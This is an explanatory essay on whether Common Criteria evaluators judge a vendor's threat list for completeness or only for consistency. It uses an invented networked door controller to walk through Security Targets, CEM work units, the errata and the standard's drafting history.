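# Whether Common Criteria evaluators judge if a threat list is complete or only if it is consistent

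## What a Common Criteria evaluation is and what a vendor declares in it

The Common Criteria (CC), or ISO/IEC 15408, is the international standard for specifying and evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls, smartcards, operating systems and office printers. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 18045, sets out step by step what evaluators must check. Practitioners call it the evaluation methodology, or CEM. Vendors have their products evaluated largely because governments and other large buyers ask for the resulting certificate.

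Every evaluation starts from a document called the Security Target (ST), in which the vendor declares what the product protects, which threats it faces, which policies it must enforce, and what the vendor assumes about the environment where it will run. A laboratory then examines the product against those declarations. Since the vendor usually writes the list of threats, a buyer has reason to ask whether anyone in the process judges if the list is complete, or whether evaluators only check that the rest of the document is consistent with it. AI developers now write their own threat models, which describe who or what could cause which harm through a model and by what steps. Outside reviewers of those threat models face the same question.

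### Who does what

The vendor normally sponsors, or pays for, the evaluation. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* page, developers contract a testing laboratory to evaluate their product, and a national certification body oversees the work. The laboratory needs a licence from that body's scheme. Its evaluators read the Security Target and the design documents, test the product, reach a verdict on each point in the methodology and report to the certification body. If the certification body accepts the report, it issues and publishes the certificate. The certification body is the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) in Germany and the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, in France. The vendor therefore writes the claims and hires the laboratory that examines them, while the certification body checks the laboratory's work.

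A certificate issued in one country is recognized in others under a treaty-like agreement, the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA). Some members run schemes that issue certificates, and the rest only accept them. Common Criteria's *News and Events* page reported 18 issuing schemes in March 2023 and 36 participants in August 2025. Members can change roles. The United Kingdom stopped issuing certificates in 2019, when its National Cyber Security Centre concluded that evaluating individual products mattered less and less to overall security and that few British vendors or buyers wanted certificates. It still recognizes certificates issued elsewhere. A recognized certificate stays on the CCRA's list of certified products for five years, then moves to an archive unless the vendor has its validity extended.

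The buyer has no formal part in this process and has to work out afterwards what the certificate is worth. Zorz (2026), in *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*, interviewed Mariia Bakhtina, a research specialist at Masaryk University whose group builds tools for analysing certification documents. Bakhtina advises procurement managers to look first for the exact product version, the assurance level with the threats and assets considered, the evaluated configuration, and whatever the vendor declared out of scope. A Security Target is usually no longer than about 100 pages, but a reader unfamiliar with how these documents are organized may need more than an hour to find this information. Bakhtina says "certified" means that the product "meets the criteria the vendor claimed, within the scope that was defined". The Canadian agency also tells buyers not to base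 a risk decision on the certificate alone, and lists the vendor's reputation and country of origin among the other things to weigh.

### The edition in force in late 2026

The current text, CC:2022, appeared in November 2022 and was the first major revision since version 3.1 Revision 5 of 2017. Common Criteria's *Transition Policy to CC:2022 and CEM:2022* (2023) gave developers, laboratories and certification bodies time to switch. According to the laboratory atsec (2023), new evaluations under version 3.1 could start until June 30, 2024, or until December 31, 2026 if they use "exact conformance". In these evaluations, the Security Target takes all its requirements from a Protection Profile, a reusable statement of security needs for a type of product. Vendors may base a CC:2022 evaluation on a Protection Profile written for version 3.1 until the end of 2027.

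ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), the fifth edition of Part 1, replaced the 2022 edition as an ISO standard in May 2026. ISO lists the main changes as updated terminology, a review of how documents claim conformance to packages of requirements, more accurate rules for modular Protection Profiles, and corrections. None of these concerns how a vendor arrives at a list of threats, and the clause that states what an evaluation concludes keeps its number and title. *May 2026* (2026), from the standards seller iTeh, lists a new edition of the methodology among that month's releases.

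A new ISO edition does not change what certification bodies apply until the CCRA also publishes it as the new Common Criteria. The CCRA did this with the 2022 text but has yet to do so with the 2026 text. Users want that step soon. CCUF (2026), the forum of the standard's users, complained in March that anyone applying CC:2022 must also work through 263 pages of errata and interpretations, which the Common Criteria's *Publications* page makes mandatory. That same month, the responsible ISO working group reported in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *WG3_LIAISON_STATEMENT_TO_CCUF_Nurnberg_March_2026* (2026) that copyright wording between ISO and the CCRA was still under discussion. The CCRA's news page carried no notice of adoption in May, and the agenda of the standard's 2026 conference in Rome, ICCC (2026), lists a talk called "The Day after CC/CEM 2026" but no adoption date. As far as the CCRA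 has announced, CC:2022 with its errata is still the edition used for recognized certificates.

The working group is also in the early stages of studying how the standard might apply to AI-based technology, including which threats are specific to that technology.

### What the vendor writes down

The example throughout is an invented networked door controller, a small box that receives unlock commands over a building's network, releases the lock on one door and keeps a log of entries. In Common Criteria terms, the box is the Target of Evaluation (TOE), the product or part of a product that the laboratory evaluates. The vendor draws the TOE's boundary. In this example, the network, the computer that sends the commands and the door itself lie outside that boundary and belong to the "operational environment".

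The Security Target first identifies the product and states which edition of the standard and which Protection Profiles, if any, the vendor claims to follow. The security problem definition comes next and contains three kinds of statement. A threat is an adverse action by some agent on an asset, which is something worth protecting. An organizational security policy is a rule that the product or its surroundings must enforce, whether or not anyone has named a threat that the rule addresses. An assumption is a statement about the surroundings that evaluators take to be true. By convention, the labels for these statements start with T, P and A respectively.

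After the problem comes the intended answer, in the form of security objectives. These are short statements in plain language, and the vendor assigns each one either to the product (labels starting with O) or to its surroundings (OE). For the door controller there is one objective for each declaration:

| What the vendor declares | The objective that answers it |
|---|---|
| T.FORGE: an outsider sends a forged unlock command | O.AUTH: the controller obeys only commands whose sender it has authenticated |
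| T.LOG: an employee alters the entry log | O.PROTECTLOG: the controller prevents changes to stored log entries |
| P.AUDIT: every unlocking is recorded | O.RECORD: the controller writes a log entry each time it releases the lock |
| A.CABINET: the controller sits in a locked cabinet | OE.CABINET: the building's operator keeps the controller in a locked cabinet |

In real Security Targets, one objective often addresses several threats, and one threat often requires several objectives, some of them assigned to the surroundings. Only an objective for the surroundings can address an assumption, because the product cannot be responsible for something the vendor has taken as given. OE.CABINET therefore adds little to A.CABINET. It makes the assumption a duty of the building's operator, whose conduct the laboratory does not examine.

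The vendor must also supply a tracing, which links each objective to the declarations it serves, and explain in a rationale why those links suffice. For T.FORGE, the vendor might argue that an outsider holds no valid credential and the controller rejects any command without one, so a forged command does not open the door. Under the standard, "countering" a threat can mean removing it, making it less likely to succeed, or limiting the damage when it does succeed. If the threat is only reduced, the vendor must argue in the rationale that the reduction is enough.

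Everything so far is in ordinary prose, so two vendors could mean quite different things by "authenticated". The vendor next translates the objectives for the product into security functional requirements, which describe in standardized language what the product does. Part 2 of the standard contains a catalogue of these requirements, written partly as forms with blanks. For O.RECORD, the vendor would take the requirement on generating audit data and fill in "release of the lock" among the events to log. For O.PROTECTLOG, the vendor would use the requirements for stored audit data, and for O.AUTH, those for authentication. OE.CABINET gets no functional requirement, since nothing in the product can fulfil it. In a second rationale, the vendor argues that a product meeting the chosen requirements achieves its objectives. CC:2022 also permits a shorter "direct rationale" Security Target, in which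 the vendor skips the objectives for the product and links threats directly to functional requirements.

Security assurance requirements, from the catalogue in Part 3, specify how the laboratory examines the product, including which design documents the vendor hands over, how much testing there is, whether evaluators look at the development site, and how hard they search for vulnerabilities. Vendors usually choose these requirements in packages defined in Part 5, the best known of which are the evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. At higher levels, the vendor must supply more evidence and the laboratory must examine it more deeply and rigorously, from basic functional testing at EAL1 to a formally verified design at EAL7. The levels do not measure how secure the product is or how many threats it withstands, so a controller evaluated against T.FORGE alone could hold a higher level than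 one evaluated against twenty threats.

### What the evaluation concludes

Together, the two rationales form a two-step argument. If the controller meets its functional requirements, it achieves O.AUTH, O.PROTECTLOG and O.RECORD. If it achieves those three and the operator achieves OE.CABINET, the controller and its surroundings counter both threats, enforce the policy and uphold the assumption. The laboratory's work, done to the depth that the assurance requirements set, gives grounds for believing that the controller meets its functional requirements, but the evaluation does not establish that the operator will lock the cabinet.

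Part 1 of the standard, Common Criteria (2022), states in clause 7.3.4 that when the product satisfies all functional and assurance requirements and its surroundings achieve all the objectives assigned to them, there is assurance that the security problem "as defined" is solved. If a building manager mounts the controller on an open wall, the conclusion no longer holds for that building, even though the product has not changed and the laboratory made no mistake. The words "as defined" also limit the conclusion to the problem the vendor wrote down.

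Suppose an outsider floods the network with traffic, and the door will not open during a fire. The vendor did not list this threat in the table. People would be locked in even if every link from T.FORGE to O.AUTH to the authentication requirement were sound and the laboratory had tested all of it carefully. Part 1 of the standard does include loss of use, along with disclosure and modification, among the harms from which a product may protect assets.

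Read literally, clause 7.3.4 means that a certificate for the door controller gives its buyer no information about threats the vendor did not list, and the standard does not cover how the vendor came up with the list. But the clause describes what follows from an evaluation, and may not cover everything that happens during one. Evaluators are security specialists who attack the product as well as read about it, and a certification body reviews their work. The introduction to Part 1 of the Common Criteria also warns that evaluating "irrelevant security properties" can yield meaningless results. It advises the authorities to check that the properties under evaluation make sense, and buyers to consider whether those properties fit their own situation. This is only introductory advice, though, and evaluators do not have to record a verdict on it. Whether the working rules require evaluators to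 look for missing threats depends first on what it would mean for a list to be complete.

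## What completeness, consistency and realism mean, and which of them the standard claims

A threat list can be called complete because the vendor has addressed every threat on it, or because no threat is missing from it. A vendor who lists one threat and addresses it meets the first definition, but may have left out nearly all the threats that matter. The difference is clearer if we split the question "is this a good threat list?" into five questions and apply each to the door controller.

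### Five questions about the door controller's list

To be well formed, a threat entry needs an agent, an asset and an adverse action. T.LOG has all three, since an employee alters the entry log. An entry such as "T.NET: the building's network is insecure" is not well formed, because it describes a condition without naming anyone who exploits it.

Consistency means that the entries do not contradict one another. The *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2004), version 2.2 of the Common Criteria evaluation methodology, gives two examples of a contradiction. One is a threat whose attack method is beyond its agent's capability, and the other is a policy that forbids connecting the product to the Internet alongside a threat from an Internet intruder. The door controller's vendor would make the first mistake by describing the employee in T.LOG as someone with no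 computer skills and no way to reach the stored log. The vendor would make the second by banning Internet connections and also making the outsider in T.FORGE an Internet intruder. Deleting either the policy or the threat would remove the second contradiction, but the right choice depends on whether installers really keep these controllers off the Internet, which cannot be determined from the document.

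Does some objective answer each declaration? This is coverage, and the vendor's list has it, since the vendor paired every declaration with an objective.

Is each threat and assumption realistic? T.FORGE looks realistic, but much depends on how the vendor describes the outsider. If the vendor describes a curious visitor with a laptop, but the people who break into such buildings buy purpose-made equipment, T.FORGE understates the danger and the vendor may choose an authentication method that stops only the visitor. A.CABINET is realistic if customers do put the controller in a locked cabinet, but not if most of them screw it to a corridor wall.

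A threat list is complete if it includes every threat that matters. The list still omits the flood of network traffic that keeps the door shut during a fire, so it is incomplete.

| Question | What one must know to answer it | The door controller's list |
|---|---|---|
| Form | The list and the standard's definitions | Passes |
| Consistency | The list | Passes |
| Coverage | The list, the objectives and the rationale | Passes |
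| Realism | How customers install the product and who attacks it | Fails on A.CABINET |
| Completeness | What could go wrong in use, whether listed or not | Fails on flooding |

Let D be the set of threats the vendor declares, and M the set of threats that matter where customers use the product. Coverage means that each threat in D has an objective that addresses it. Completeness means that every threat in M is also in D. The definitions of coverage, form and consistency do not involve M, so an evaluator can check all three from the documents. To judge realism or completeness, the evaluator has to know something about M, and therefore about buildings, burglars and fires.

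Deleting a threat therefore never harms coverage. If a vendor deletes T.FORGE along with O.AUTH, the shorter list is still well formed, consistent and fully covered. Common Criteria's *CC:2022* (2022) allows a Protection Profile to contain policies alone, so a vendor may list no threats, in which case coverage of threats holds trivially.

One tracing rule does make the threat list slightly more complete. Every objective must trace back to at least one declaration, so a vendor who claims that the controller keeps working under heavy traffic has to declare a threat or policy that the claim addresses. This adds threats the vendor already claims to counter, but not those the vendor never thought of or would rather not counter.

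Completeness is harder to define than the notation suggests, because somebody has to decide what belongs in M. A burglar can saw through the door, for example, but no door controller could prevent that. Version 2.1 of the Common Criteria, from August 1999, contains a note that writers need not list every possible threat, only those "relevant for secure TOE operation". Completeness also depends on how entries are worded. Suppose an outsider records a genuine unlock command and sends it again the next night. If T.FORGE includes replay, the list covers the threat; otherwise the threat is missing. The vendor could avoid these questions by declaring a single threat broad enough to cover everything ("someone misuses the controller"), but then it would be very hard to argue in a rationale that the objectives suffice.

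M also depends on the assumptions. Because of A.CABINET, M excludes the passer-by who opens the casing and bridges two wires. If the building has no cabinet, that passer-by belongs in M but is missing from D. An unrealistic assumption can therefore hide a missing threat from a reviewer who reads only the threats.

### "Complete" and "sound" in the standard's vocabulary

According to section 3.2 of the 2004 Common Criteria methodology, the aim of evaluating a Protection Profile is to determine whether it is "complete", "sufficient" and "sound". A profile is complete if its security requirements counter each threat and enforce each policy. It is sufficient if the requirements are appropriate for those threats and policies, and sound if it is internally consistent.

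Suppose T.FORGE is the only threat in a profile for door controllers. The profile is complete because its authentication requirement counters T.FORGE. It is sufficient if the authentication is strong enough for the outsider described, and sound if nothing else in the profile conflicts with that description. An evaluator could truthfully report that the profile meets all three criteria even if it permits a controller to trap people in a fire.

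Both "complete" and "sound" are weaker here than in ordinary use. "Complete" means coverage. In logic, a sound argument must have true premises and a conclusion that follows from them, but a profile can be "sound" in the 2004 sense even if its premises are false everywhere customers install the product.

The current Common Criteria uses "complete" in much the same way. In clause 7.2.5, the security problem definition is "completely covered" when each element in it has at least one objective tracing to it. Elsewhere the word applies to requirements. Some functional requirements depend on others, so a vendor who selects one on encryption will normally need one on generating keys. According to the Common Criteria, these dependencies make it harder to overlook a necessary requirement and so improve "the completeness of the ST". They help prevent omissions only after the vendor has decided which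 threats the product faces, so they would not help the door controller's vendor think of fires.

Clause 7.2.8 even contains the statement "All threats are countered", though with the same "as defined" limit as clause 7.3.4. But a buyer who hasn't read these definitions and hears that evaluators found a Security Target complete and consistent could easily take that as a statement about M.

### The threat list as an axiom

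The Common Criteria treats the security problem definition as "axiomatic" and places the process of deriving it outside the standard's scope (Part 1, clause 7.1). A note adds that the usefulness of an evaluation's results "strongly depends" on the quality of that definition, and that it is often worth spending significant resources to derive a good one. The note is only advisory, and it refers readers to a separate document for guidance on deriving the definition.

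The vendor's threat list resembles a set of axioms in some ways, but it also describes the world and can be wrong about it. Mathematicians check whether axioms are well formed and consistent and work out what follows from them, without proving the axioms themselves. Questions about the list's form, consistency and coverage fit that pattern.

Clause 7.1 alone also does not settle whether evaluators judge the threat list itself. Its explanation of "axiomatic" excludes from evaluation only the *process* of deriving the list, so an evaluator could ignore how the vendor arrived at the list and still judge the result. But the word "axiomatic" suggests that evaluators accept the result as well.

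The drafters don't explain the design in the clause, but older texts suggest some reasons. Before the Common Criteria, European governments had their own criteria, published as the Department of Trade and Industry's *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria* (1991), or ITSEC. ITSEC distinguishes a system, meaning a particular installation with known users, from a product that anyone can buy and build into many systems. A system faces real threats that somebody can determine. A product's designer can make only general assumptions about where it will be used, and the buyer has to check that those assumptions match the actual site. On this view there is no single M to compare the list with, since a hospital and a warehouse face different threats through the same controller.

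This is a good argument against demanding one perfect list for every customer, but a much weaker one against asking whether a list suits the *type* of product. People may need to leave through a door in an emergency in either a hospital or a warehouse, and a laboratory that has examined a dozen door controllers will have a fair idea of how attackers defeat them.

The 1999 Common Criteria also calls for evaluation to lead to "objective and repeatable results", so that owners can defend their decisions to rely on a product and national authorities can recognize each other's findings. Two laboratories with the same documents should agree on whether each threat has an objective, but they might well disagree on whether flooding is a threat that matters. A vendor who failed in one country could then try another.

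Yet the same drafters conceded that applying the criteria involves subjective as well as objective elements. Evaluators already have to judge whether the rationale for T.FORGE is convincing. Looking for omitted threats is more open-ended, because the evaluator must also decide when to stop. That seems a reason to limit the search, for instance to threats already known for the product type, rather than to have no search at all.

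A third view is that buyers are entitled to decide what they need. NIST and NSA's *Federal Criteria for Information Technology Security Workshop Proceedings* (1993) records this view at a meeting the two agencies held on a draft American standard. Some participants doubted the value of evaluating a Protection Profile. They felt that consumer needs "do not have to be evaluated", and that evaluators should instead examine how a product satisfied them. On this view, if a bank wants protection against forged commands and does not care about flooding, a laboratory should not tell the bank that it is mistaken.

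The objection to the design that seems hardest to answer concerns who writes the threat list. The workshop's participants thought that by far the most significant difference between the two kinds of document was that consumer groups produce Protection Profiles and vendors produce Security Targets. When a vendor writes a Security Target without following a profile, the threats in it are the vendor's account of what the buyer should worry about, rather than the buyer's own statement of need, and the vendor gains from keeping the list short. Deference to the customer is no reason to accept that account unexamined, but clause 7.1 applies to profiles and Security Targets alike.

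### Assumptions, and where the product ends

The rule on assumptions is stricter in form. Under clause 7.1.4 of the current Common Criteria, evaluators treat assumptions as true and do not test them. A vendor may make assumptions only about the operational environment, such as the room, the staff or the network connections, and never about how the product behaves. The drafters explain that an evaluation consists of examining the vendor's assertions about the product, which the evaluator cannot do by assuming they are true. The door controller's vendor may assume a locked cabinet but may not assume that the controller rejects forged commands.

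Evaluators leave assumptions untested because the laboratory has only the controller, not the customers' buildings. Similarly, under the Department of Trade and Industry criteria of 1991, the evaluator "must assume" that people will follow the operating procedures the sponsor specifies, because the sponsor will not usually have evidence from actual use.

The ban on assumptions about the TOE has limited force, however, because the vendor decides which parts of the product the TOE includes. The current Common Criteria explicitly permits assumptions about "the non-TOE part of the product". Clause 7.2.3 also covers third-party components for which no evaluation evidence is available. The vendor has to place them in the operational environment and state, as an objective for that environment, that they work as intended. If the door controller contains a network module from a supplier who will not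 release its design, the module counts as part of the operational environment, even though it is soldered inside the box. The vendor has then assumed nothing about the TOE, but the customer relies on a component that the laboratory assumed would work properly.

A vendor can also assume so much that the product is of little use. Common Criteria version 3.1 (2006) gives the examples of a firewall that is secure only if everyone able to connect through it is benign, and an operating system that is secure only on a PC with no network connection and no disk drives. In such cases, the vendor had to put extra information in the product overview so that potential buyers were not misled. The 2004 Common Criteria methodology has a similar provision for missing functions. If an evaluator noticed that a product lacked a function expected of its type, as with a firewall that cannot be connected to networks,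 the evaluator had to determine whether the product description adequately discussed the absence.

These provisions rely on the evaluator or the vendor knowing what is normal for a firewall, which nobody can learn from the threat list. So the drafters accepted the use of outside knowledge about a product type, but they used it to require an explanation and left the decision to buyers. This protects only buyers who read Security Targets closely.

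### How the wording changed

Much of the substance of the "axiomatic" clause was already in ITSEC in 1991, before the word was used. The sponsor of an evaluation determined the threats. For a system, the sponsor did this by examining the real environment. For a product, the sponsor had to "decide what threats to security the product should address" and describe the "assumed threats" in a product rationale. The Department of Trade and Industry text excluded discussion of risk analysis from its scope, much as clause 7.1 excludes deriving the threat list. But the text made the sponsor responsible for the accuracy of the security target, which implies that a target can be inaccurate.

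The Americans began with more ambitious terms. Section 3.5 of NIST and NSA's *Federal Criteria for Information Technology Security* (1992), the draft that the workshop discussed, concerned the analysis of a profile's "technical soundness" and "usefulness". A consistent profile is not necessarily useful, since usefulness depends on whether anybody has the problem that the profile describes. The workshop participants wanted procedures that would make vetting profiles routine, but they thought vetting "inherently difficult" and remembered a lot of arguing over the evaluation classes in an earlier US standard. According to the NIST and NSA proceedings, one subgroup preferred to leave selection largely to the market, so that the profiles that lasted would be those that vendors built products for and buyers cited in their procurements. This would test demand, and a profile could pass while leaving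 out a threat that neither vendors nor buyers had noticed.

The Common Criteria drew on both the US draft and ITSEC. In version 2.1, from 1999, the goal of evaluating a profile was to show that it was "complete, consistent, and technically sound" and suitable as a statement of requirements. Usefulness was not mentioned in that phrase. The text already used the word "axiomatic", but only for assumptions. The threat list was to identify every threat "perceived by the security analysis as relevant", and a risk assessment was to add how likely each attack was, how likely it was to succeed and what damage it might do. Version 2.1 therefore treated threats as the findings of an analysis rather than its starting point, though it did not guarantee that the analyst had perceived them all.

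Versions 2.x also required a profile to identify and explain any "known or presumed threats" to the assets against which protection would be required, according to the Common Criteria methodology of January 2004. Under the guidance for this requirement, evaluators had to determine that all *identified* threats were clearly explained, with an agent, an attack and an asset, so they had nothing to examine if nobody had identified a threat. Read by itself, "known" would suggest a test of completeness against what the trade knows, and a list without replayed unlock commands would fail if every locksmith had heard of them. The words "against which protection will be required" weakened the phrase further, since the profile's writer could decide which protection to require.

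Two months later the drafters removed the ambiguity. Version 2.4 of the Common Criteria, a trial text of March 2004, appears to be the first to call the threats and policies "axiomatic" as well as the assumptions. It allows two exceptions. The statements must be proper threats, policies or assumptions that meet the rules for each, and the whole must be internally consistent. In the terms used above, the drafters allowed examination of form and consistency but not of realism or completeness, and none of the other versions states this division as clearly.

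Common Criteria version 3.0 (2005) has the same clause without the exceptions. In the foreword, the drafters say they want to eliminate redundant evaluation activities and cut back those that contributed little to assurance. They may have removed the exceptions for that reason, or because they thought them too obvious to state.

How complete a threat list can be depends partly on which threats the standard has a place for, and this also changed in these years. In the 2004 and 2005 texts, the development environment could help counter a threat, and the examples include a malicious employee of the developer who modifies the source code and a cleaner who steals design information. The door controller's vendor could have listed a programmer who plants a secret unlocking code. Version 3.1 of the Common Criteria, from September 2006, dropped both examples and lets only the product and its operational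 environment counter threats. A laboratory may still inspect the vendor's premises if the chosen assurance requirements call for it, but the planted code no longer fits naturally on the threat list.

Version 3.1 also introduced the statement that evaluators do not test assumptions, and the explanation of why assumptions may never concern the product. The 2022 text qualifies this, as the 2006 text did not, by stating that evaluations of Security Targets and profiles "help detect unrealistic assumptions" for the type of product and environment, and that such assumptions "can become unacceptable". This is the closest clause 7.1 comes to a claim about realism, but it does not fit easily with the statement that nobody tests assumptions, and it has no counterpart for unrealistic or missing threats. The text also does not specify who decides that an assumption has become unacceptable. An evaluator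 who wanted to reject A.CABINET on these grounds would need a step in the methodology under which to fail it.

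## What evaluators are told to check, step by step

Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the edition of the evaluation methodology for CC:2022, gives the steps that evaluators follow. Fewer than two of its 471 pages cover the vendor's threats, policies and assumptions, while about twelve cover the requirements that the vendor derives from them.

The evaluator reaches a verdict on each step, which is called a work unit. In the label ASE_SPD.1-2, ASE is the class of tasks for evaluating a Security Target, SPD is the family for the security problem definition, 1 is the component, and 2 is the work unit. Some families have several components, for different depths of evaluation or different kinds of document. The families that matter most for the threat list are ASE_SPD, ASE_OBJ (objectives) and ASE_REQ (requirements).

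For all three families, the methodology lists only the Security Target as evidence. The door controller's vendor does not have to supply burglary statistics, a survey of where customers mount the box, or reports of past attacks on similar products. No unit in these families requires the evaluator to look for such material either.

### How an evaluator reaches a verdict

Most work units open with "check" or "examine", and the methodology defines both verbs. Checking means reaching a verdict by simple comparison, which takes no special expertise, while examining requires analysis and an evaluator's expertise. So an evaluator checks that every objective has an entry in the tracing, and examines whether the accompanying argument is sound.

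The verdict is inconclusive until the evaluator has enough to decide between pass and fail. The whole evaluation passes only if every part does. A failed unit does not have to end the project, since the vendor can rewrite the faulty passage and resubmit it.

Some units state a condition for failure. For instance, if no objective traces back to a threat, the evaluator must fail the unit that covers that threat. Other units only require the evaluator to decide whether the document meets the requirement. Evaluators also cannot pass evidence that they cannot understand or that contains an obvious inconsistency, meaning one they come across while doing the work. They do not have to search the whole document for contradictions at every step.

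If a unit concerns something that a Security Target legitimately leaves out, the evaluator counts the unit as satisfied.

### The threat list itself

ASE_SPD has four work units. The evaluator first checks that the vendor describes the threats (ASE_SPD.1-1), then examines whether each one has a threat agent, an asset and an adverse action (ASE_SPD.1-2). The vendor may add the agent's expertise, resources, opportunity and motivation, but does not have to. For T.FORGE, the threat of a forged unlock command, the vendor can therefore describe the agent as just "an outsider".

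Under ASE_SPD.1-3, policies must be rules or guidelines for the product or its surroundings, and the vendor must explain them clearly enough for a reader to trace objectives to them. Under ASE_SPD.1-4, the vendor must explain each assumption in enough detail for consumers to tell whether their own surroundings match it. According to the Common Criteria methodology, customers who misunderstand an assumption may use the product where it does not work securely.

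A.CABINET, the assumption that the controller sits in a locked cabinet, might not pass ASE_SPD.1-4 at first. "Locked cabinet" leaves open whether a thin metal box with a standard key is enough, and whether the cleaners may have a copy of the key. An evaluator can reasonably ask the vendor to settle both points. Once the vendor writes "a steel cabinet to which only the security manager holds the key", buyers can check whether their own cabinets match the description, and the assumption passes. It passes even if no customer has ever owned such a cabinet, because the evaluator judges only whether buyers can make that comparison.

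If the vendor lists no threats and derives all the objectives from policies and assumptions, the two units on threats do not apply, so the evaluator counts them as satisfied. The door controller's vendor could replace T.FORGE with a policy that the controller obeys only authenticated commands, and T.LOG with a policy that nobody changes stored log entries. The product and its tests might stay much the same, but the buyer would no longer read anything about outsiders or dishonest employees.

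None of the four units covers consistency. An evaluator who finds a ban on Internet connections alongside a threat from an Internet intruder can object under the general rule on obvious inconsistencies, but has no separate step for comparing the declarations with one another. Of the five questions about a threat list (form, consistency, coverage, realism and completeness), ASE_SPD fully addresses only form, though it also requires clarity.

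ASE_SPD has only one component, whereas vulnerability analysis has five of increasing depth. At a higher assurance level, the evaluator searches the product more deeply for weaknesses but examines the threat list under the same work units.

### From threats to objectives, and from objectives to requirements

Coverage takes up far more of the evaluator's time. These are the main units for an ordinary Security Target, one in which the vendor states objectives for the product:

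| Work unit | Verb | What the evaluator determines |
|---|---|---|
| ASE_OBJ.2-2 | Check | Each objective for the product traces back to at least one threat or policy |
| ASE_OBJ.2-3 | Check | Each objective for the surroundings traces back to at least one threat, policy or assumption |
| ASE_OBJ.2-4 | Examine | The objectives linked to each threat are suitable to counter it |
| ASE_OBJ.2-5 | Examine | The objectives linked to each policy are suitable to enforce it |
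| ASE_OBJ.2-6 | Examine | The objectives linked to each assumption are suitable to uphold it |
| ASE_REQ.2-15 | Examine | The vendor has met each requirement's dependencies on other requirements, or justified not doing so |
| ASE_REQ.2-16 | Examine | The functional requirements linked to each objective for the product are suitable to meet it |
| ASE_REQ.2-17 | Check | The vendor explains the choice of assurance requirements |
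| ASE_REQ.2-18 | Examine | The requirements do not conflict with one another |

"Suitable" covers two tests. The first is sufficiency, which means that if the controller and its surroundings achieve every objective linked to a threat, that must be enough to counter it. The second is necessity, which means that each linked objective must help counter the threat. A vendor who links O.RECORD, the objective of logging every unlocking, to T.FORGE would have to explain how a log helps against forged commands.

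A link in the tracing is not enough by itself to justify an objective. But if the objective only states the intent to prevent a threat, the justification can be a single sentence, which the methodology gives as "Security Objective X directly counters Threat Y". The objective O.AUTH, which requires the controller to accept commands only from authenticated senders, nearly restates T.FORGE, so that sentence might be enough.

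Evaluators have to think more about less direct answers to a threat. Suppose the vendor answers T.LOG, an employee altering the entry log, with a weekly backup of the log. An employee could let a friend in and erase the entry before the next backup. The methodology doesn't define when a threat is "sufficiently" mitigated, so the evaluator needs some idea of what dishonest employees do to decide whether a week is too long. Evaluators therefore do apply knowledge of the world to threats, at least to those already on the list.

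The product need not help counter a listed threat. The vendor could keep T.LOG on the list and assign it to the surroundings, with an objective that the building's operator employs only trustworthy people. If the operator achieved that objective, no employee would alter the log, so the objective is sufficient even though the controller does nothing to counter the threat.

ASE_REQ.2-16 applies the same two tests to the product's objectives and its functional requirements. ASE_REQ.2-18 calls for more technical skill. In one of the methodology's examples of a conflict, the vendor requires the product to log who did what and to let certain people read the log, but also to prevent those people from observing some of the actions. In another, the product must delete information it no longer needs but also be able to return to an earlier state that depends on that information. An expert can find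 both conflicts without knowing where the product is used.

ASE_REQ.2-17 is the most permissive of the nine. Any explanation for the choice of assurance requirements is correct as long as it is coherent and not obviously inconsistent with the rest of the Security Target.

A "direct rationale" Security Target omits the objectives for the product. For these, evaluators use ASE_OBJ.1 and ASE_REQ.1, and they apply the same tests of sufficiency and necessity to check the functional requirements directly against the threats or policies.

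### What the errata changed

Certification bodies must apply these units with their official corrections. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board publishes the corrections in *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025), which reached version 1.2 in October 2025. Version 1.2 still appeared to be the latest in late May 2026, when the technical community that maintains the Protection Profile for dedicated security components updated its profile to match it (DSC iTC, 2026).

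In entries 53 to 68, which concern the methodology's Security Target chapter, the Board does not change ASE_SPD or ASE_OBJ. It rewrites parts of ASE_REQ, and all of these changes are mandatory.

The most important change is that the evaluator now checks that every functional requirement in an ordinary Security Target traces back to at least one objective for the product. The 2022 text required each objective to have functional requirements, but did not explicitly require the reverse. A vendor could have dropped O.PROTECTLOG, the objective of preventing changes to stored log entries, and kept the matching requirement even though it no longer had a purpose. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board noticed that the rules for Protection Profiles already included the missing check and added it for Security Targets.

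Another correction applies to direct rationale Security Targets, where the evaluator originally had to fail the work unit if any threat had no functional requirement. The Board pointed out that an objective for the operational environment can also counter a threat, so the evaluator now fails the unit only if a threat has neither. In both kinds of Security Target, the rationale must now "justify" that the requirements are suitable, instead of "demonstrate", the word used in the 2022 text.

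Under these corrections, evaluators check more strictly that the parts of the document connect to each other, but they have no new task concerning threats the vendor left out of the list.

The 2026 ISO edition of the methodology, which the recognition arrangement has not yet adopted, may be worded differently. ISO lists reviewed and updated work units among the main changes. The new edition's contents list still has a single ASE_SPD component, about a page long, and the same ASE_OBJ and ASE_REQ components.

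### Taking a threat off the door controller's list

Suppose the door controller's vendor learns that an employee with a service cable can alter the entry log, and that a fix would delay the product by six months. The vendor would rather the laboratory not look at the log, so it considers removing T.LOG from the Security Target.

If the vendor deletes T.LOG and changes nothing else, the Security Target fails ASE_OBJ.2-2, because O.PROTECTLOG traced back only to T.LOG and now traces back to nothing. The vendor can repair this by linking O.PROTECTLOG to P.AUDIT, the policy that every unlocking is recorded. The evaluator would then consider whether protecting the stored entries helps enforce that policy. It probably does, since a record is of little use if anyone can erase it. The Security Target then passes, and the laboratory still has to test the log's protection. The buyer loses only the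 information that employees are among the people who might attack the log.

That repair does not help a vendor who wants to keep the log out of the evaluation. Suppose the vendor instead deletes T.LOG, O.PROTECTLOG and the functional requirement on protecting stored audit data. Each remaining threat still has an agent, an asset and an adverse action. O.AUTH still traces back to T.FORGE, O.RECORD to P.AUDIT and OE.CABINET to A.CABINET, and each of these declarations has the same objective as before. The requirements for authentication and for generating audit data still serve O.AUTH and O.RECORD, so the evaluator passes every work unit.

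P.AUDIT still has support, though an evaluator might argue otherwise for the same reason that made the repair plausible. The policy is that every unlocking is *recorded*, and the controller does record it. In the original Security Target, O.RECORD was the only objective linked to P.AUDIT, and the evaluator accepted it as sufficient. Neither the policy nor the objective has changed since.

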